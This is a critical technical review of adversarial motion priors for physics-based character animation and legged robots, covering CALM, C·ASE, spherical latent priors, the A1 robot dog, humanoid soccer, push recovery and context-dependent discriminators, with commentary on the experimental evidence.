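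The divergence now applies to each piece of motion separately, so doing well on one skill cannot make up for neglecting another. This works only if the discriminator uses the code, so it is also trained to reject genuine transitions paired with the wrong code.

CALM was trained on 160 clips totaling over 30 minutes. In a user study, raters compared 40 reference motions with the character's three attempts at each. They judged 78% of CALM's attempts similar to the reference, and 35% of ASE's. Without the wrong-code examples, CALM's figure fell to 62%.

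Variety improved much less. Tessler and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise which clip a movement came from and used it to compute an Inception Score for movements generated from random codes. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each movement and the movements are spread over many clips. A character that performed 20 clips equally often, all perfectly recognisable, would score 20. CALM scored 19.8 and ASE 18.6, out of a maximum of 160 for 160 clips. This does not mean that CALM learned only 20 skills, because similar clips that confuse the classifier also lower the score. Still, CALM's main improvement was in producing the requested movement, and Tessler and colleagues call mode collapse an open challenge. Codes for idle clips, for instance, could produce tiny unrealistic movements that slowly shifted the character across the floor.

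Because its codes correspond to known clips, CALM offers another way to restrict a high-level policy. To make the character crouch-walk in a given direction, Tessler and colleagues rewarded the high-level policy for the direction and for choosing codes close to that of a crouch-walking clip:

$$r_t = e^{-\|u_t - d_t^*\|^2/4} + e^{-4\,\|\hat z - z_t\|^2}$$

Here $u_t$ is the character's direction of movement, $d_t^*$ is the commanded direction and $\hat z$ is the code of the wanted clip. This stage uses no discriminator, so there are no discriminator errors to exploit, but the balance between the two terms needed delicate tuning.

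For whole tasks, rules then replaced reward, such as running towards the target until it is half a metre away, then attacking, then standing idle. The character scored between 0.96 and 1 on reaching a location and striking a target, without any training on those tasks. Because there is no task reward, the character cannot learn to exploit one. The drawback is that a person has to plan the solution in advance, which AMP was meant to make unnecessary.

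### Labels, and gaps between the codes

Dou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *C·ASE*, attributed mode collapse to pooling the transitions from very different skills. They gave every clip a skill label. The policy received the label and a code, while the discriminator received the label with each transition but not the code. They also sampled a skill more often when the discriminator could easily tell the character's version from the original, so that hard skills got more practice. To help with agile movements, they let the policy apply small artificial forces to the body, which would be impossible on a real robot.

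Dou and colleagues also made the coverage test stricter. The original test concealed much of the collapse because one accidental match was enough for a clip to count as covered. By that measure, ASE's coverage looked competitive with C·ASE's. For the stricter test, they generated 10,000 trajectories and counted a clip only if it received more than a set fraction of an even share of the matches. At 10% of an even share, C·ASE covered 91% of the clips, CALM 71% and ASE 66%. At 50%, CALM fell to 43% and ASE to 40%.

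C·ASE also produced 44.3% of the possible transitions between clips, compared with 28.4% for CALM and 25.4% for ASE. ASE's figure is higher than the 10% reported in 2022, but this is not evidence of a better policy, because Dou and colleagues used ten times as many trajectories and only 87 of the original 187 clips, as the rest were not public.

The test somewhat favours C·ASE. Each trajectory started from a random label, and each label stood for one clip, so the evenness came partly from the input. ASE and CALM received random codes, which may not be spread evenly over the clips.

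For CALM, many random codes correspond to no clip. Its encoder packs each clip's codes into a small region, smaller still for short clips, and leaves large areas between these regions untrained. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Uniformly Distributed Embedding Clusters of Stylistic Skills for Physically Simulated Characters*, tested this on 123 varied motions. For every frame of the clips, they found the most similar frame the character produced and scored the similarity. With codes from clips, CALM reproduced 80.2% of the frames with a score above 0.5. With codes from anywhere on the sphere, the share fell to 57.1%, and the character sometimes struggled to hold a posture.

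Putting the codes on a sphere therefore keeps a high-level policy from choosing codes that are too large, but the policy can still choose codes from the gaps. If a code in a gap produced a lurch that helped with the task, the task reward would reinforce the lurch.

Liu and colleagues spread the clips evenly over the sphere and trained the policy on codes scattered around the centre of each clip's region, which left fewer gaps. Random codes then reproduced 94.3% of the frames. A code between two regions can still produce a movement that belongs to neither skill.

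In their experiments on the Strike task, a high-level policy using CALM often toppled the target by rotating the wrist instead of swinging the sword. This satisfies the task reward and the rule about touching the target only with the sword, but it is unlikely to be the attack a designer intended. C·ASE solved collapse with separate labels, but the high-level policy then had to choose a label as well as a code, and it switched labels so often that the character's jitter got worse.

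Variety can also disappear within a single clip. Liu and colleagues observed that policies trained this way tend to repeat an easy part of a clip that satisfies the discriminator with little risk, much as the 2021 character shuffled instead of performing a front flip. On attack sequences of up to five strikes, CALM covered 53.1% of the frames on average and C·ASE 73.7%. Their own method covered 80.7% by giving the policy and the discriminator an input for how far through the clip the character should be. In effect, this restores the timing signal that AMP had removed, but only for cases where a user wants one particular clip from start to finish.

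Conditioning on a code also has limits when the task is far from the data. The humanoid model in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) can perform tasks defined by new rewards without further training. It moves more like a human than policies that only maximise reward, but it sometimes moves unnaturally, particularly when falling or standing, and struggles with movements on the ground.

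Designers teaching only a few skills can use simpler remedies. *Learning Multi-Skill Legged Locomotion Using Conditional Adversarial Motion Priors* (2025) gives one discriminator a code for walking, running or jumping. *Push the Limit* (2026), which teaches a humanoid to sprint and corner, uses a separate discriminator for each of four skills, and *Humanoid Dodgeball* uses one for each direction of escape. Survival bias reappeared in reverse in *Push the Limit*, where the policy learned to end episodes early when the style reward could be negative. The designers shifted the reward so that it could not fall below zero.

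### Copying a tracking policy onto the sphere

In *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained the low-level policy to learn its codes without adversarial training. They first trained a policy to track clips, with a reward that combined tracking accuracy, an AMP-style score and an energy penalty. A tracking policy has to attempt every clip it receives, so it cannot skip the difficult ones. They then trained a second policy to reproduce the tracker's actions from a code.

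In each state $s$, the tracker supplies an action $a^*$ for the next part of the clip. An encoder turns that part of the clip into a code $z_1$, and the new policy's action $a_1$ should equal $a^*$. Copying alone would train only the codes that come from clips and leave the rest of the sphere meaningless. Training therefore also draws a random code $z_2$, which leads to an action $a_2$, and minimises

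$$\|a_1 - a^*\|^2 + w_d\,w_c\,\|a_2 - a^*\|^2, \qquad w_d = e^{-0.1\,\|z_2 - z_1\|}, \qquad w_c = 1 + \left|\min\left(0, D(s,a_2)\right)\right|$$

The weight $w_d$ is larger for random codes close to the clip's code. The weight $w_c$ grows when a discriminator, which here judges actions instead of movements, classifies $a_2$ as unlike the tracker's. The tracker's action determines the direction of the correction, and the discriminator adjusts only its strength. Discriminator errors therefore benefit a policy less than they do when the discriminator supplies the reward.

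The data totaled about two hours, including about eight minutes of public boxing clips. The rest came from one experienced kickboxer. Tan and colleagues compared their method with a plain spherical latent space trained only by imitation, and with two kinds of variational autoencoder (VAE), networks that compress movement into a code and reconstruct it. One of these, the VQ-VAE, uses a fixed set of codes instead of a continuous range.

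| Code space | Clips tracked successfully | Random trials without a fall after 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 99.8% | 10.2% |
| VQ-VAE | 99.0% | 12.4% |
| Plain sphere | 100% | 0.1% |
| Spherical Latent Motion Prior | 100% | 99.8% |

All four could track the clips, so tracking did not reveal how badly three of them would handle random codes. The plain sphere did worst, which confirms that the shape of the space does not prevent this failure unless training spreads the codes across it.

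Staying upright does not show variety, since a character that stood still would also score close to 100%. The formula could make unrelated codes behave alike. Two codes on the sphere are at most 2 apart, so $w_d$ only falls from 1 to 0.82, and training pulls the action for a random code towards the tracker's almost regardless of distance. Minimising squared error then favours an average of these actions. Tan and colleagues show random codes producing punches, kicks and footwork, which suggests that any such loss of variety was not large-scale, but they did not measure coverage. Their comparison with ASE also rests on example movements. ASE stayed upright but fell into repetitive, small arm swings, and an encoder reward can allow differences that small.

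They then had two simulated characters fight each other, with a high-level policy choosing the codes for each. When the reward included terms for facing the opponent, staying close and making contact, the characters often stood near each other without striking properly. Adding an AMP style reward made the movement more realistic but led to repetitive punching. With rewards only for hits and knockdowns, the characters punched, kicked, dodged and countered. The low-level policy was the same in all three cases and had already learned varied movements, so the style reward appears to have narrowed the behaviour at the task stage. This judgement is also based on example fights, and Tan and colleagues did not report how often each kind of attack occurred.

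## Motion priors on physical robots, 2022 to 2026

Most of the results so far come from simulation, where policies are trained and tested in the same physics engine, so a policy that exploits an error in the engine will do well in both. Physical robots provide an independent test, because a trick that depends on simulated feet gripping or bouncing in ways that real feet don't will fail on them.

Testing on a real robot only exposes tricks that depend on simulator errors, since a real robot can stamp or shuffle as well as a simulated one. Researchers also seldom run a policy that might break the robot, so the worst policies are rarely tested. Success on hardware may also be due as much to other precautions as to the motion prior. Robot studies typically use domain randomisation, which varies properties such as friction, mass and motor strength during training so that the policy cannot rely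 on one exact version of the physics. Some robots also cap motor torque.

### A robot dog with 4.5 seconds of reference data

In 2022, Escontrela and colleagues tried AMP on a physical robot, the A1, a quadruped that is much easier to keep upright than a humanoid. The reference data was 4.5 seconds of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning. The reward gave a weight of 0.65 to style and 0.35 to the task, which was following commanded speeds and turning rates. Training took 16 hours on one GPU and covered about 4.2 years of simulated movement.

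They compared this policy with one trained on the 13 hand-written style terms by Rudin and colleagues, and with one that had no style reward. To measure energy use, they computed the mechanical cost of transport, which is power divided by weight and speed:

$$\text{COT} = \frac{\sum_{\text{motors}} [\tau\dot\theta]^+}{W\,\|v\|}$$

Here $\tau$ is a motor's torque, $\dot\theta$ is its speed, $W$ is the robot's weight and $v$ is its velocity. The plus sign means that only positive work counts.

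| Commanded speed (m/s) | Speed with AMP | Speed with hand-written style | Speed with no style reward | COT with AMP | COT with hand-written style | COT with no style reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 1.07 | 1.54 | 14.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1.37 | 8.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.11 | 1.28 | 1.22 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 6.05 |
| 1.6 | 1.52 | 1.67 | 1.61 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 5.18 |

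The policy without a style reward followed the commands best, with an average error of less than 0.02 m/s, so it would have been chosen on task performance alone. But it vibrated its feet against the floor and used between 4.6 and 13 times as much energy as the AMP policy. The other two policies both had an average error of 0.06 m/s, although the AMP policy was always too slow and the one with the hand-written reward was always too fast.

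Training with AMP gave a cost of transport 21 to 32% lower than training with the hand-written reward. Escontrela and colleagues attribute this to the dog's efficient gaits, which is plausible, but their baseline was one existing reward with a very light torque penalty and no energy term. A heavier penalty might have narrowed the gap. The cost-of-transport formula also omits the electricity a motor uses to hold a joint still under load.

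On the real robot, the AMP policy followed changing commands and got through a course with sharp turns. It switched from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 m/s. This showed that natural movement transfers to a real robot. The vibrating policy was run only in simulation, so the experiment did not test whether it would have failed on the robot.

### From simulated to real humanoids

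Tang, Hiraoka and colleagues (2023), in *HumanMimic*, brought the method to a model of JAXON, a full-sized humanoid. Their reference data was 42.6 seconds of standing, squat-walking, walking and running. With a plain Wasserstein loss, whose scores have no limits, the discriminator soon gave the clumsy early movements very large negative scores. The style reward was $e^{D}$, so it was almost zero and the policy learned nothing. They therefore squashed the scores:

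$$L(D) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[\tanh(\eta D)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\tanh(\eta D)\right] + \text{gradient penalty}$$

with $\eta$ between 0.1 and 0.5. The function $\tanh$ levels off at −1 and 1, so the discriminator soon gains nothing from more extreme scores.

With this loss, the simulated robot switched from standing to walking to running as the commanded speed rose to 5 m/s, even though no clip showed a change of gait. With GAIL's logarithmic loss, it learned only a tiptoe walk close to its standing posture, a case of mode collapse. But Tang and colleagues trained only once with each loss and did not try AMP's least-squares loss.

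Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots*, did make that comparison, with a humanoid that learned to find a ball with its camera and kick it into a goal. For each frame of the policy's movement, they measured the distance to the most similar frame in the reference data. Most distances were small with the Wasserstein loss, while least squares produced a second cluster of large distances, mainly from kicks that had collapsed. The measure cannot show whether a policy covers all the clips, because a robot that kept repeating one recorded step would score very well.

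In *HumanMimic*, Tang and colleagues tested their trained policy in a second simulator rather than on a physical robot. The policy recovered from a push and climbed stairs with 5 cm steps. This is a weaker test than one on a robot, since both simulators may contain the same error.

Ma, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *StyleLoco*, ran their policy on a real Unitree H1 humanoid. They wanted a robot that could follow commands not covered by the clips. First they trained a teacher policy in simulation without clips, using a hand-written reward and information that a real robot lacks, such as exact contact forces. They then trained a student with two least-squares discriminators, one comparing its movement with the teacher's and the other with human clips:

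$$r = r_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{teacher}}\,r_{\text{teacher}} + w_{\text{dataset}}\,r_{\text{dataset}}$$

The real H1 moved stably outdoors at 3 m/s. It also walked with a limp after training with limping clips and a teacher that walked normally.

In simulation, the student scored 5.49 for following commanded speeds, compared with 4.23 for a policy trained only with the human clips, but it used 25% more energy. The teacher's discriminator rewards the student for moving like a policy trained with a hand-written reward, so some of that policy's inefficiency may carry over. The method also still requires reward engineering, since the teacher's reward has 27 terms over two training stages, including penalties for foot slip, body roll and moving the upper-body joints away from a default pose.

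### The penalties that remained

Other researchers kept hand-written penalties alongside the prior. Flores Alvarez and colleagues worked with Cosmo, a 25 kg entertainment robot whose head makes up 16% of its mass. *DAMP* trains a humanoid to cross stairs, slopes and rubble without cameras. The table lists the hand-written terms in both projects' rewards and in the soccer reward, except those for the task and for staying upright and active.

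| What the term concerns | Flores Alvarez and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | *DAMP* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Changes in joint targets | Abrupt head and leg actions, body acceleration | Abrupt actions, joint acceleration |
| Feet | Impact force, angle, height | Distance between the feet, direction of the kick | Slip, contact force, time in the air |
| Posture | None | Head pointing at the ball | Level body, default joint positions |
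| Limits and collisions | None | Joint limits, collisions | Joint limits, joint speeds, collisions |
| Energy | None | None | Motor power |

The title of the 2022 robot dog paper calls motion priors good substitutes for complex reward functions. That was accurate for the dog, whose prior replaced all 13 style terms, but in none of these humanoid studies did the prior replace every style term.

Some of the remaining terms cover things that motion clips cannot show, such as forces. Cosmo's clips were also misleading, because the retargeting ignored the wide protective shells on the robot's feet, and the shells pass through each other in the reference motion. A discriminator trained on such clips is unlikely to penalise foot positions that would make the real shells collide.

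Other reward terms describe the style that the prior should teach. Wang and colleagues recorded 30 seconds of people kicking with the arch of the foot, because the arch gives better control than the toe. Their reward still includes a bonus for moving the foot sideways when it touches the ball and an equal penalty for moving it forwards. They also needed a symmetry loss like the one Yu and colleagues used in 2018. Without it, the robot kicked mostly with one foot and walked around the ball to get into position. Each of those kicks might look natural, so a discriminator that scores short transitions would hardly discourage the robot from favouring one foot.

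Some of the work also shifts from designing the reward to choosing the clips. Cosmo couldn't walk safely using only its first clips, which included walking and standing poses, so Flores Alvarez and colleagues added movements recorded from a conventional controller running on the robot. Without the controller's movements, the robot took rapid, ineffective steps, and without the standing poses, it nearly jumped when it began to walk.

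A motion prior therefore seems to reduce reward engineering for humanoids without replacing it, though even the reduction is hard to confirm. Seo and colleagues got two real humanoids to walk with no prior and fewer than 10 reward terms, while *DAMP*, which handles harder terrain, uses 14 in addition to its prior. None of these studies reports how much tuning time the prior saved. Designers may also give the prior little weight. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* uses 127 walking clips but gives the style reward a weight of only 0.1, compared with 0.65 for the robot dog.

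The signs in these reward formulas are worth checking before reuse. Flores Alvarez and colleagues give the style reward as $\log D$ in one place and $-\log D$ in another. The formulas printed for the soccer robot and for *DAMP* give a higher reward to movement that looks less like the clips. These are presumably misprints, since the robots learned from their clips.

### Removing the prior or the penalties

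The motion prior alone did not prevent hard landings. When Flores Alvarez and colleagues kept the prior but removed the reward for foot height or the one against stumbling, then trained again, the robot stepped faster and its feet hit the ground with dangerous spikes of force.

As the prior's weight rose from 0.4 to 0.9, the score for movement similar to the clips improved, but the safety score fell from 0.720 to 0.679. The reported spread of the safety scores was about 0.11, so this is weak evidence of a trade-off.

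The soccer experiment did the reverse, removing the prior and keeping all the hand-written terms. The simulated robot moved aggressively and its feet struck the ground in rapid alternation during kicks, but it could still earn a high task reward this way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that more reward shaping could in principle have fixed this, but only with a lot of tuning. Walking, turning and kicking also became harder to tell apart in the robot's joint movements.

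With the prior, the real robot scored in about 80 to 90% of attempts from positions near the goal and 60 to 70% from harder positions further back, with ten attempts at each position. It never fell. These rates are close to those in simulation, which suggests that the policy did not depend on simulator errors. A team using the controller also won two robot soccer championships in 2025, scoring 76 goals and conceding 11. The policy without the prior did not go through the same hardware trials, so these results don't show how much the prior contributed.

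*DAMP* comes closest to the missing experiment, because it also tested a policy without the prior on a real robot. In simulation, it measured success by the average terrain level reached. The terrain became harder whenever the robot covered more than half the required distance.

| Terrain | Level with the prior | Level without the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 5.76 | 4.74 |
| Slopes | 5.84 | 4.89 |
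| Rough ground | 5.89 | 4.32 |

The policy without the prior still did reasonably well on the real robot, which was tested 20 times on each terrain and difficulty. But on the hardest terrain it swayed, lifted its legs too high and knocked its ankles together. So the hand-written terms were enough for the robot to walk, and the prior made it steadier. Removing the component that helps the policy estimate the robot's state from noisy sensors did more harm than removing the prior.

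These comparisons probably favour the prior, because designers choose the penalty weights for a reward that includes it, then remove it without adjusting them. *DAMP* reports that training without the prior was more sensitive to the reward weights and took longer to tune. A fairer test would give two teams the same amount of time, one with a prior and one without.

*Natural Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Generative Motion Prior* (2025) partly avoids this problem by adding a prior to two existing methods that do not use AMP. Without the prior, both methods scored lowest for naturalness but followed the commanded speed relatively well. Adding it made the movement more natural. This matches the robot dog results, where the least natural policy was the most accurate.

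A prior can also hinder some movements. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a real humanoid to walk, goose-step, climb stairs, run and jump. It concludes that priors help with periodic gaits that depend on stability, but designers should weaken or remove them for highly dynamic movements.

### Momentum and contact forces

A shove that changes a 33 kg humanoid's velocity by 3 m/s instantly changes its momentum by 99 newton-seconds, but its joint angles change only as the robot reacts. A discriminator that scores joint movement therefore responds late, and it may give high rewards again once the pose looks normal, even if the body is still rocking. In one simulated sideways push, the torso of a humanoid controlled by an AMP policy swayed by 10 to 15 degrees for almost two seconds.

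The discriminator in *ADP*, by Lee and colleagues, receives these features instead:

$$z_t = \left[v^{\text{com}},\; L,\; \dot L^{xy},\; \hat f^{\text{left}},\; \hat f^{\text{right}},\; c^{\text{left}},\; c^{\text{right}}\right]$$

Here $v^{\text{com}}$ is the velocity of the centre of mass, and $\dot L^{xy}$ is the rate of change of the horizontal angular momentum. The forces on the feet, $\hat f$, are fractions of the robot's weight, and each $c$ is 1 if that foot touches the ground and 0 otherwise. The angular momentum $L$ is a sum over the links of the body:

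$$L = \sum_i \left[ I_i\,\omega_i + (p_i - p^{\text{com}})\times m_i\,(v_i - v^{\text{com}}) \right]$$

Each link contributes to the robot's angular momentum through its own spin and its motion around the centre of mass. A network could in principle compute the angular momentum from joint velocities, the pelvis's motion and the masses of the links. But it could not infer from a pose how two feet on the ground share the load.

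The discriminator receives eight successive sets of these features, together with the commanded speed and the robot's error in following it. Under the same sideways push, the ADP policy brought the robot's tilt below 3 degrees within about 1.5 seconds.

Lee and colleagues measured the largest push after which a policy stayed upright in more than 80% of trials. This threshold was 115.5 N·s for ADP and 99.0 N·s for AMP, an improvement of 16.7%. They increased the pushes in steps of 0.5 m/s, or 16.5 N·s for this robot, so the gain is one step. The AMP threshold also conflicts with another of their results, in which AMP stayed upright in only 73.4% of trials at 99 N·s. By their definition, its threshold should then be at most 82.5 N·s, which would make the improvement at least 40%.

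Average recovery time was 4.76 seconds with AMP and 2.48 seconds with ADP, a 47.9% reduction. Part of this reduction came from fewer falls, because each fall counted as a fixed penalty time. The published averages imply a penalty of 10.5 to 11.1 seconds. Excluding falls, ADP took about 1.7 seconds to recover, about a third less time than AMP, which took about 2.5 to 2.7 seconds.

The error in following the commanded velocity after a push fell by 35.4%. This may be partly because ADP's discriminator takes that error as an input, which the AMP discriminator apparently did not. The error is small in the reference data, so a robot that strays far from the commanded velocity looks unlike the data and loses reward.

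Lee and colleagues also tried the new features without a discriminator, using a hand-written formula for the distance from the average of each type of reference motion. The resulting policy survived 14.1% of the 99 N·s pushes, compared with 91.4% for ADP and 5.5% for a policy trained on the task reward alone. One likely reason is that the averages blend different phases of the gait. A foot that is on the ground half the time has an average contact value of 0.5, a value that no single moment of walking has. A discriminator can instead learn which feature values occur together.

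ADP's ability to survive pushes depended heavily on the choice of features. It still survived 82.0% of the pushes without the contact forces, but only 45.3% without angular momentum and 30.5% without the contact values, both worse than AMP's result.

All these figures come from simulation. Lee and colleagues also pushed a real Unitree G1 by hand and filmed ADP and AMP side by side, but only as a demonstration. Hardware measurements would be especially useful for this method because its style reward depends on simulated contact forces, so a policy could earn it with forces that real feet would not produce. The robot dog's vibration likewise depended on inaccurate contact physics.

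### Human ratings of naturalness

None of these studies of adversarial priors reports people's ratings of whether a movement looks natural, which would be an independent test. They rely instead on the researchers' own impressions or on measures closely related to the training reward. Flores Alvarez and colleagues measured style with a discriminator, and Wang and colleagues used distances in the discriminator's feature space. A policy that had learned to exploit gaps in those features could score well on both measures.

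Few humanoid studies of any kind include human ratings of how natural the movement looks. In *Benchmarking the Full-Order Model Optimization Based Imitation* (2023), 51 people, most of whom had never worked with walking robots, watched videos of three robot gaits and rated their naturalness on a five-point scale. A gait trained with reference trajectories had the highest median, 4.0, and the other two had medians of 3.6 and 2.3. In *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024), 46 people chose the more natural of two ten-second clips. The clips were labeled only as left and right, so viewers weren't told which method produced each one, but the humanoids were simulated.

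In the same way, viewers could compare videos of two robots, one trained with the prior and one without it, moving at the same speed on the same terrain.

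## Natural movement in the wrong situation, and priors that depend on context

A crouch looks natural when someone is getting up from the floor but odd in the middle of a walk. In 2021, Peng and colleagues left the task out of their discriminator's inputs, so it could not distinguish between these situations. This meant they didn't have to label the clips, but also that any movement that occurs somewhere in the clips can earn style reward at any time.

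Suppose a designer wants a humanoid that walks, runs and gets up after falls, and pools three clips of equal length, one for each skill. Suppose also that every command in training is to walk. With the least-squares reward and a perfect discriminator, the average style reward per step would be:

| What the robot does when told to walk | All three clips pooled | Walking clip only |
|---|---|---|
| Walks all the time | 0.44 | 0.75 |
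| Spends 5% of its steps on recovery movements | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Divides its time equally between walking, running and recovery | 0.75 | 0.31 |

With pooled clips, the robot that follows its commands exactly receives the lowest style reward. In the second row, each recovery step gets 0.98 and each walking step gets 0.45. If task and style have equal weights, crouching raises the total reward unless it lowers the task reward by more than 0.53. Under the 2021 heading reward, standing still when the command is 1 m/s lowers the task reward by only 0.22.

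Giving all three commands equally often during training would remove this incentive, since a robot that performed each skill on command would earn 0.75 per step. But a robot that ran when told to walk and crouched when told to run would also earn 0.75, as long as the overall proportions matched the clips. Only the task reward could distinguish the two robots, and a reward for speed and direction has no term for crouching.

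### A discriminator for each skill

In *Advanced Skills through Multiple Adversarial Motion Priors in Reinforcement Learning*, Vollenweider, Bjelonic and colleagues (2022) described a related problem. When several sets of clips suit the same task, an AMP policy may learn the easiest style or a hybrid, and an operator cannot choose which style it uses. They gave each skill its own discriminator, clips and buffer of policy transitions. The command to the policy includes a selector for the active skill, and only that skill's discriminator computes the style reward and trains on the resulting movement. In the example above, this replaces the pooled column with the walking-only column.

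Their robot had four legs with wheels for feet. A single policy learned to make it walk, duck under a table and stand up on its hind legs. The policy needed about 300 more training epochs than single-skill policies to reach its highest rewards, but it eventually performed as well. They did not compare it with a policy trained on pooled clips, so the experiment does not show how much harm pooling would have done.

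Sitting down again was harder. A hand-written reward worked in simulation, but the real robot fell forward onto its extended front legs, and the torque in its knees exceeded the safety limit. Vollenweider and colleagues then used a reversed recording of the robot standing up as reference data. With this prior, the robot bent its hind knees to lower itself before tipping forward. The researchers also had to switch off the task reward for a while after each command to sit, because the reward for keeping the body level made the robot hurry and abandon the style, even though the reference clips suited the situation.

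### Adding the surroundings to the discriminator's inputs

A selector helps little when the right movement depends on where objects are. In *Synthesizing Physical Character-Scene Interactions*, Hassan, Guo and colleagues (2023) wanted simulated characters to sit on chairs, lie down on sofas and carry boxes, so they gave the discriminator the object's position and orientation relative to the character. A sitting movement then scores well only when a chair is in the right place.

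The reference data then has to include the objects. Hassan and colleagues used 100 minutes of people sitting and lying down on seven objects, plus 15 clips of someone carrying one box. During training they swapped in about 350 other pieces of furniture and varied their sizes. On furniture not used in training, the characters sat down in 90.4% of trials and lay down in 90.2%. They delivered boxes of various sizes in 94.3% of trials.

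These figures measure whether the hips, head or box ended up near a target, so they are weak evidence of whether the movement suited the object. The main experiments also lack a comparison with a discriminator that receives only information about the body. The inputs do not describe the object's shape, so a discriminator can learn to detect that a character is sitting down in front of a chair instead of on it, but not that the seat is unusually high.

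Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) did run such a comparison for terrain in *T-GMP*. Their discriminator receives a map of the ground's height around a full-sized humanoid, and a generative network supplies reference movements suited to that map. The robot learned to hold its arms out on a narrow beam and to lower its body on stairs. Without the map in the discriminator's inputs, the success rate in simulation fell from 96.9% to 81.4% on the beam and from 93.8% to 82.4% going down stairs, but it hardly changed going up stairs. Ordinary AMP reached 86.7% on the beam, better than the version without the map, so the drop there may exaggerate how much the map helps.

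### Switching priors by body tilt

For falls, the relevant context is the robot's state. *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (2025) used separate discriminators for walking and recovery. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) added a rule that chooses between two discriminators at every training step. Its reference data was similar to the example above, with one clip of walking, one of running, and one of falling and getting up.

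The rule uses $g_z$, the vertical component of gravity in the robot's own frame, which is −1 when the robot is upright and 0 when it lies flat. If $|g_z + 1| > 0.6$, the recovery discriminator computes the style reward. Otherwise, the locomotion discriminator does. The locomotion discriminator also receives the commanded speed as a fraction $\hat v$ of the maximum. Its reference transitions come from the running clip with probability $\hat v$ and from the walking clip with probability $1 - \hat v$. At half the maximum speed, the target is therefore an even mixture of walking and running transitions rather than a jog.

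Using one policy, a real Unitree G1 got up from lying on its front and on its back, then walked and ran. The switching rule operates only during training, so the robot didn't need a mode selector. But Lu and colleagues report no success rates and no comparison with a pooled prior.

They describe the threshold as a tilt of about 37 degrees, but their formula gives a different angle. For a tilt of $\theta$, $g_z = -\cos\theta$, so the condition is $1 - \cos\theta > 0.6$, or a tilt of more than 66 degrees. The sine of 37 degrees is 0.6, which may explain the error. If the code follows the formula, walking and running clips provide the style reward for a robot that is leaning at 50 degrees and well into a fall. They also provide it for a robot that is kneeling with its torso upright and has not finished getting up. So even a rule with one number is a new specification that a designer can get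 wrong.

### Learning which clips are relevant

Mo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control*, tried to avoid writing such rules. Their method learns a relevance score $R(c, x)$ between −1 and 1 for each pairing of a context $c$, such as the location of the target, with a short piece of movement $x$. The score determines how much each piece of reference motion counts in that context:

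$$w(c,x) = \frac{e^{\alpha R(c,x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[e^{\alpha R(c,x')}\right]}$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how sharply the weights differ, and their average over the clips is 1. To learn $R$, training raises the relevance of the policy's movement to the context at moments when the policy did better than its value function had predicted. A second loss term links the contexts to recorded movements, because the policy's early attempts may not resemble any clip.

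An ordinary AMP discriminator, the base prior, still trains on all clips equally. A small additional network, the adapter, receives both the movement and the context and adds a correction to the base discriminator's output. Only the adapter uses the relevance weights.

When the task was to reach a location, the method came to favour long walking clips for a near target straight ahead and fast running for a distant one. The return rose on all five simulated tasks, from 408 to 467 for reaching a location and from 299 to 480 for moving one way while facing another. The gains were smaller when the method was built on a score-matching prior. The method was also less sensitive than AMP to the mix of clips in the dataset. When Mo and colleagues repeated every walking clip 100 times, AMP's return fell by 11.5% and their method's by 2.8%.

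Weighting clips by relevance does not explain all of the improvement over AMP. In the dribbling task, AMP's return was 319 and the full method's was 456, but an adapter that treated every clip as equally relevant reached 441. Shuffling the weights between clips gave 453, although both versions learned more slowly. In a ball-dodging task, these two versions stayed close to AMP's return of 424, while the full method reached 458.

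A more serious concern is that "relevant" here means useful for the task reward. A motion prior is supposed to restrain the task reward, but here the task reward helps determine which clips count as relevant. The reward for reaching a location has no penalty for excess speed, so running may count as relevant where a designer would have wanted walking. The clips still limit the damage, since the adapter's reference motions include a lunge only if someone recorded one. But the higher returns could come from better-chosen movements or from a weaker restraint. Mo and colleagues did not measure movement quality, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

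### Four directions for a robot that dodges balls

*Humanoid Dodgeball* uses a hand-written rule to choose among its four discriminators. The rule predicts where the ball will pass closest to the robot's pelvis, takes the horizontal direction away from that point and rounds it to left, right, forward or backward. If there is no such direction, the rule picks a discriminator at random.

In simulation, a Unitree G1 dodged 95.1% of balls that would take 0.8 to 1.2 seconds to arrive, 64.6% of those that would take 0.4 to 0.8 seconds, and 11.8% of faster ones. PAC-MAN, a rival method that also uses a motion prior, dodged 79.2%, 36.8% and 5.9% in the same three groups, but used much less motor power. A real EngineAI PM01 humanoid dodged 22 of 30 thrown balls, was hit six times and fell twice.

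With a single discriminator for all 90 clips, the simulated robot rarely dodged forward, a case of mode collapse. It also dodged fewer balls and fell more often. This is fairly direct evidence for dividing the clips among several discriminators, because the rest of the reward stayed the same. The direction of the dodge also depended on a separate task reward for moving in the escape direction, which has six times the weight of the style reward. The discriminators receive only joint angles from two successive steps, without the pelvis's velocity.

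### Movement at the boundary between priors

Dividing the clips by direction creates boundaries where the style reward switches from one set of clips to another. If the robot's best escape direction is 44 degrees to the left of straight ahead, its style reward comes from the forward clips, but at 46 degrees it comes from the leftward ones. *Humanoid Dodgeball* does not report how well the robot dodges near these boundaries.

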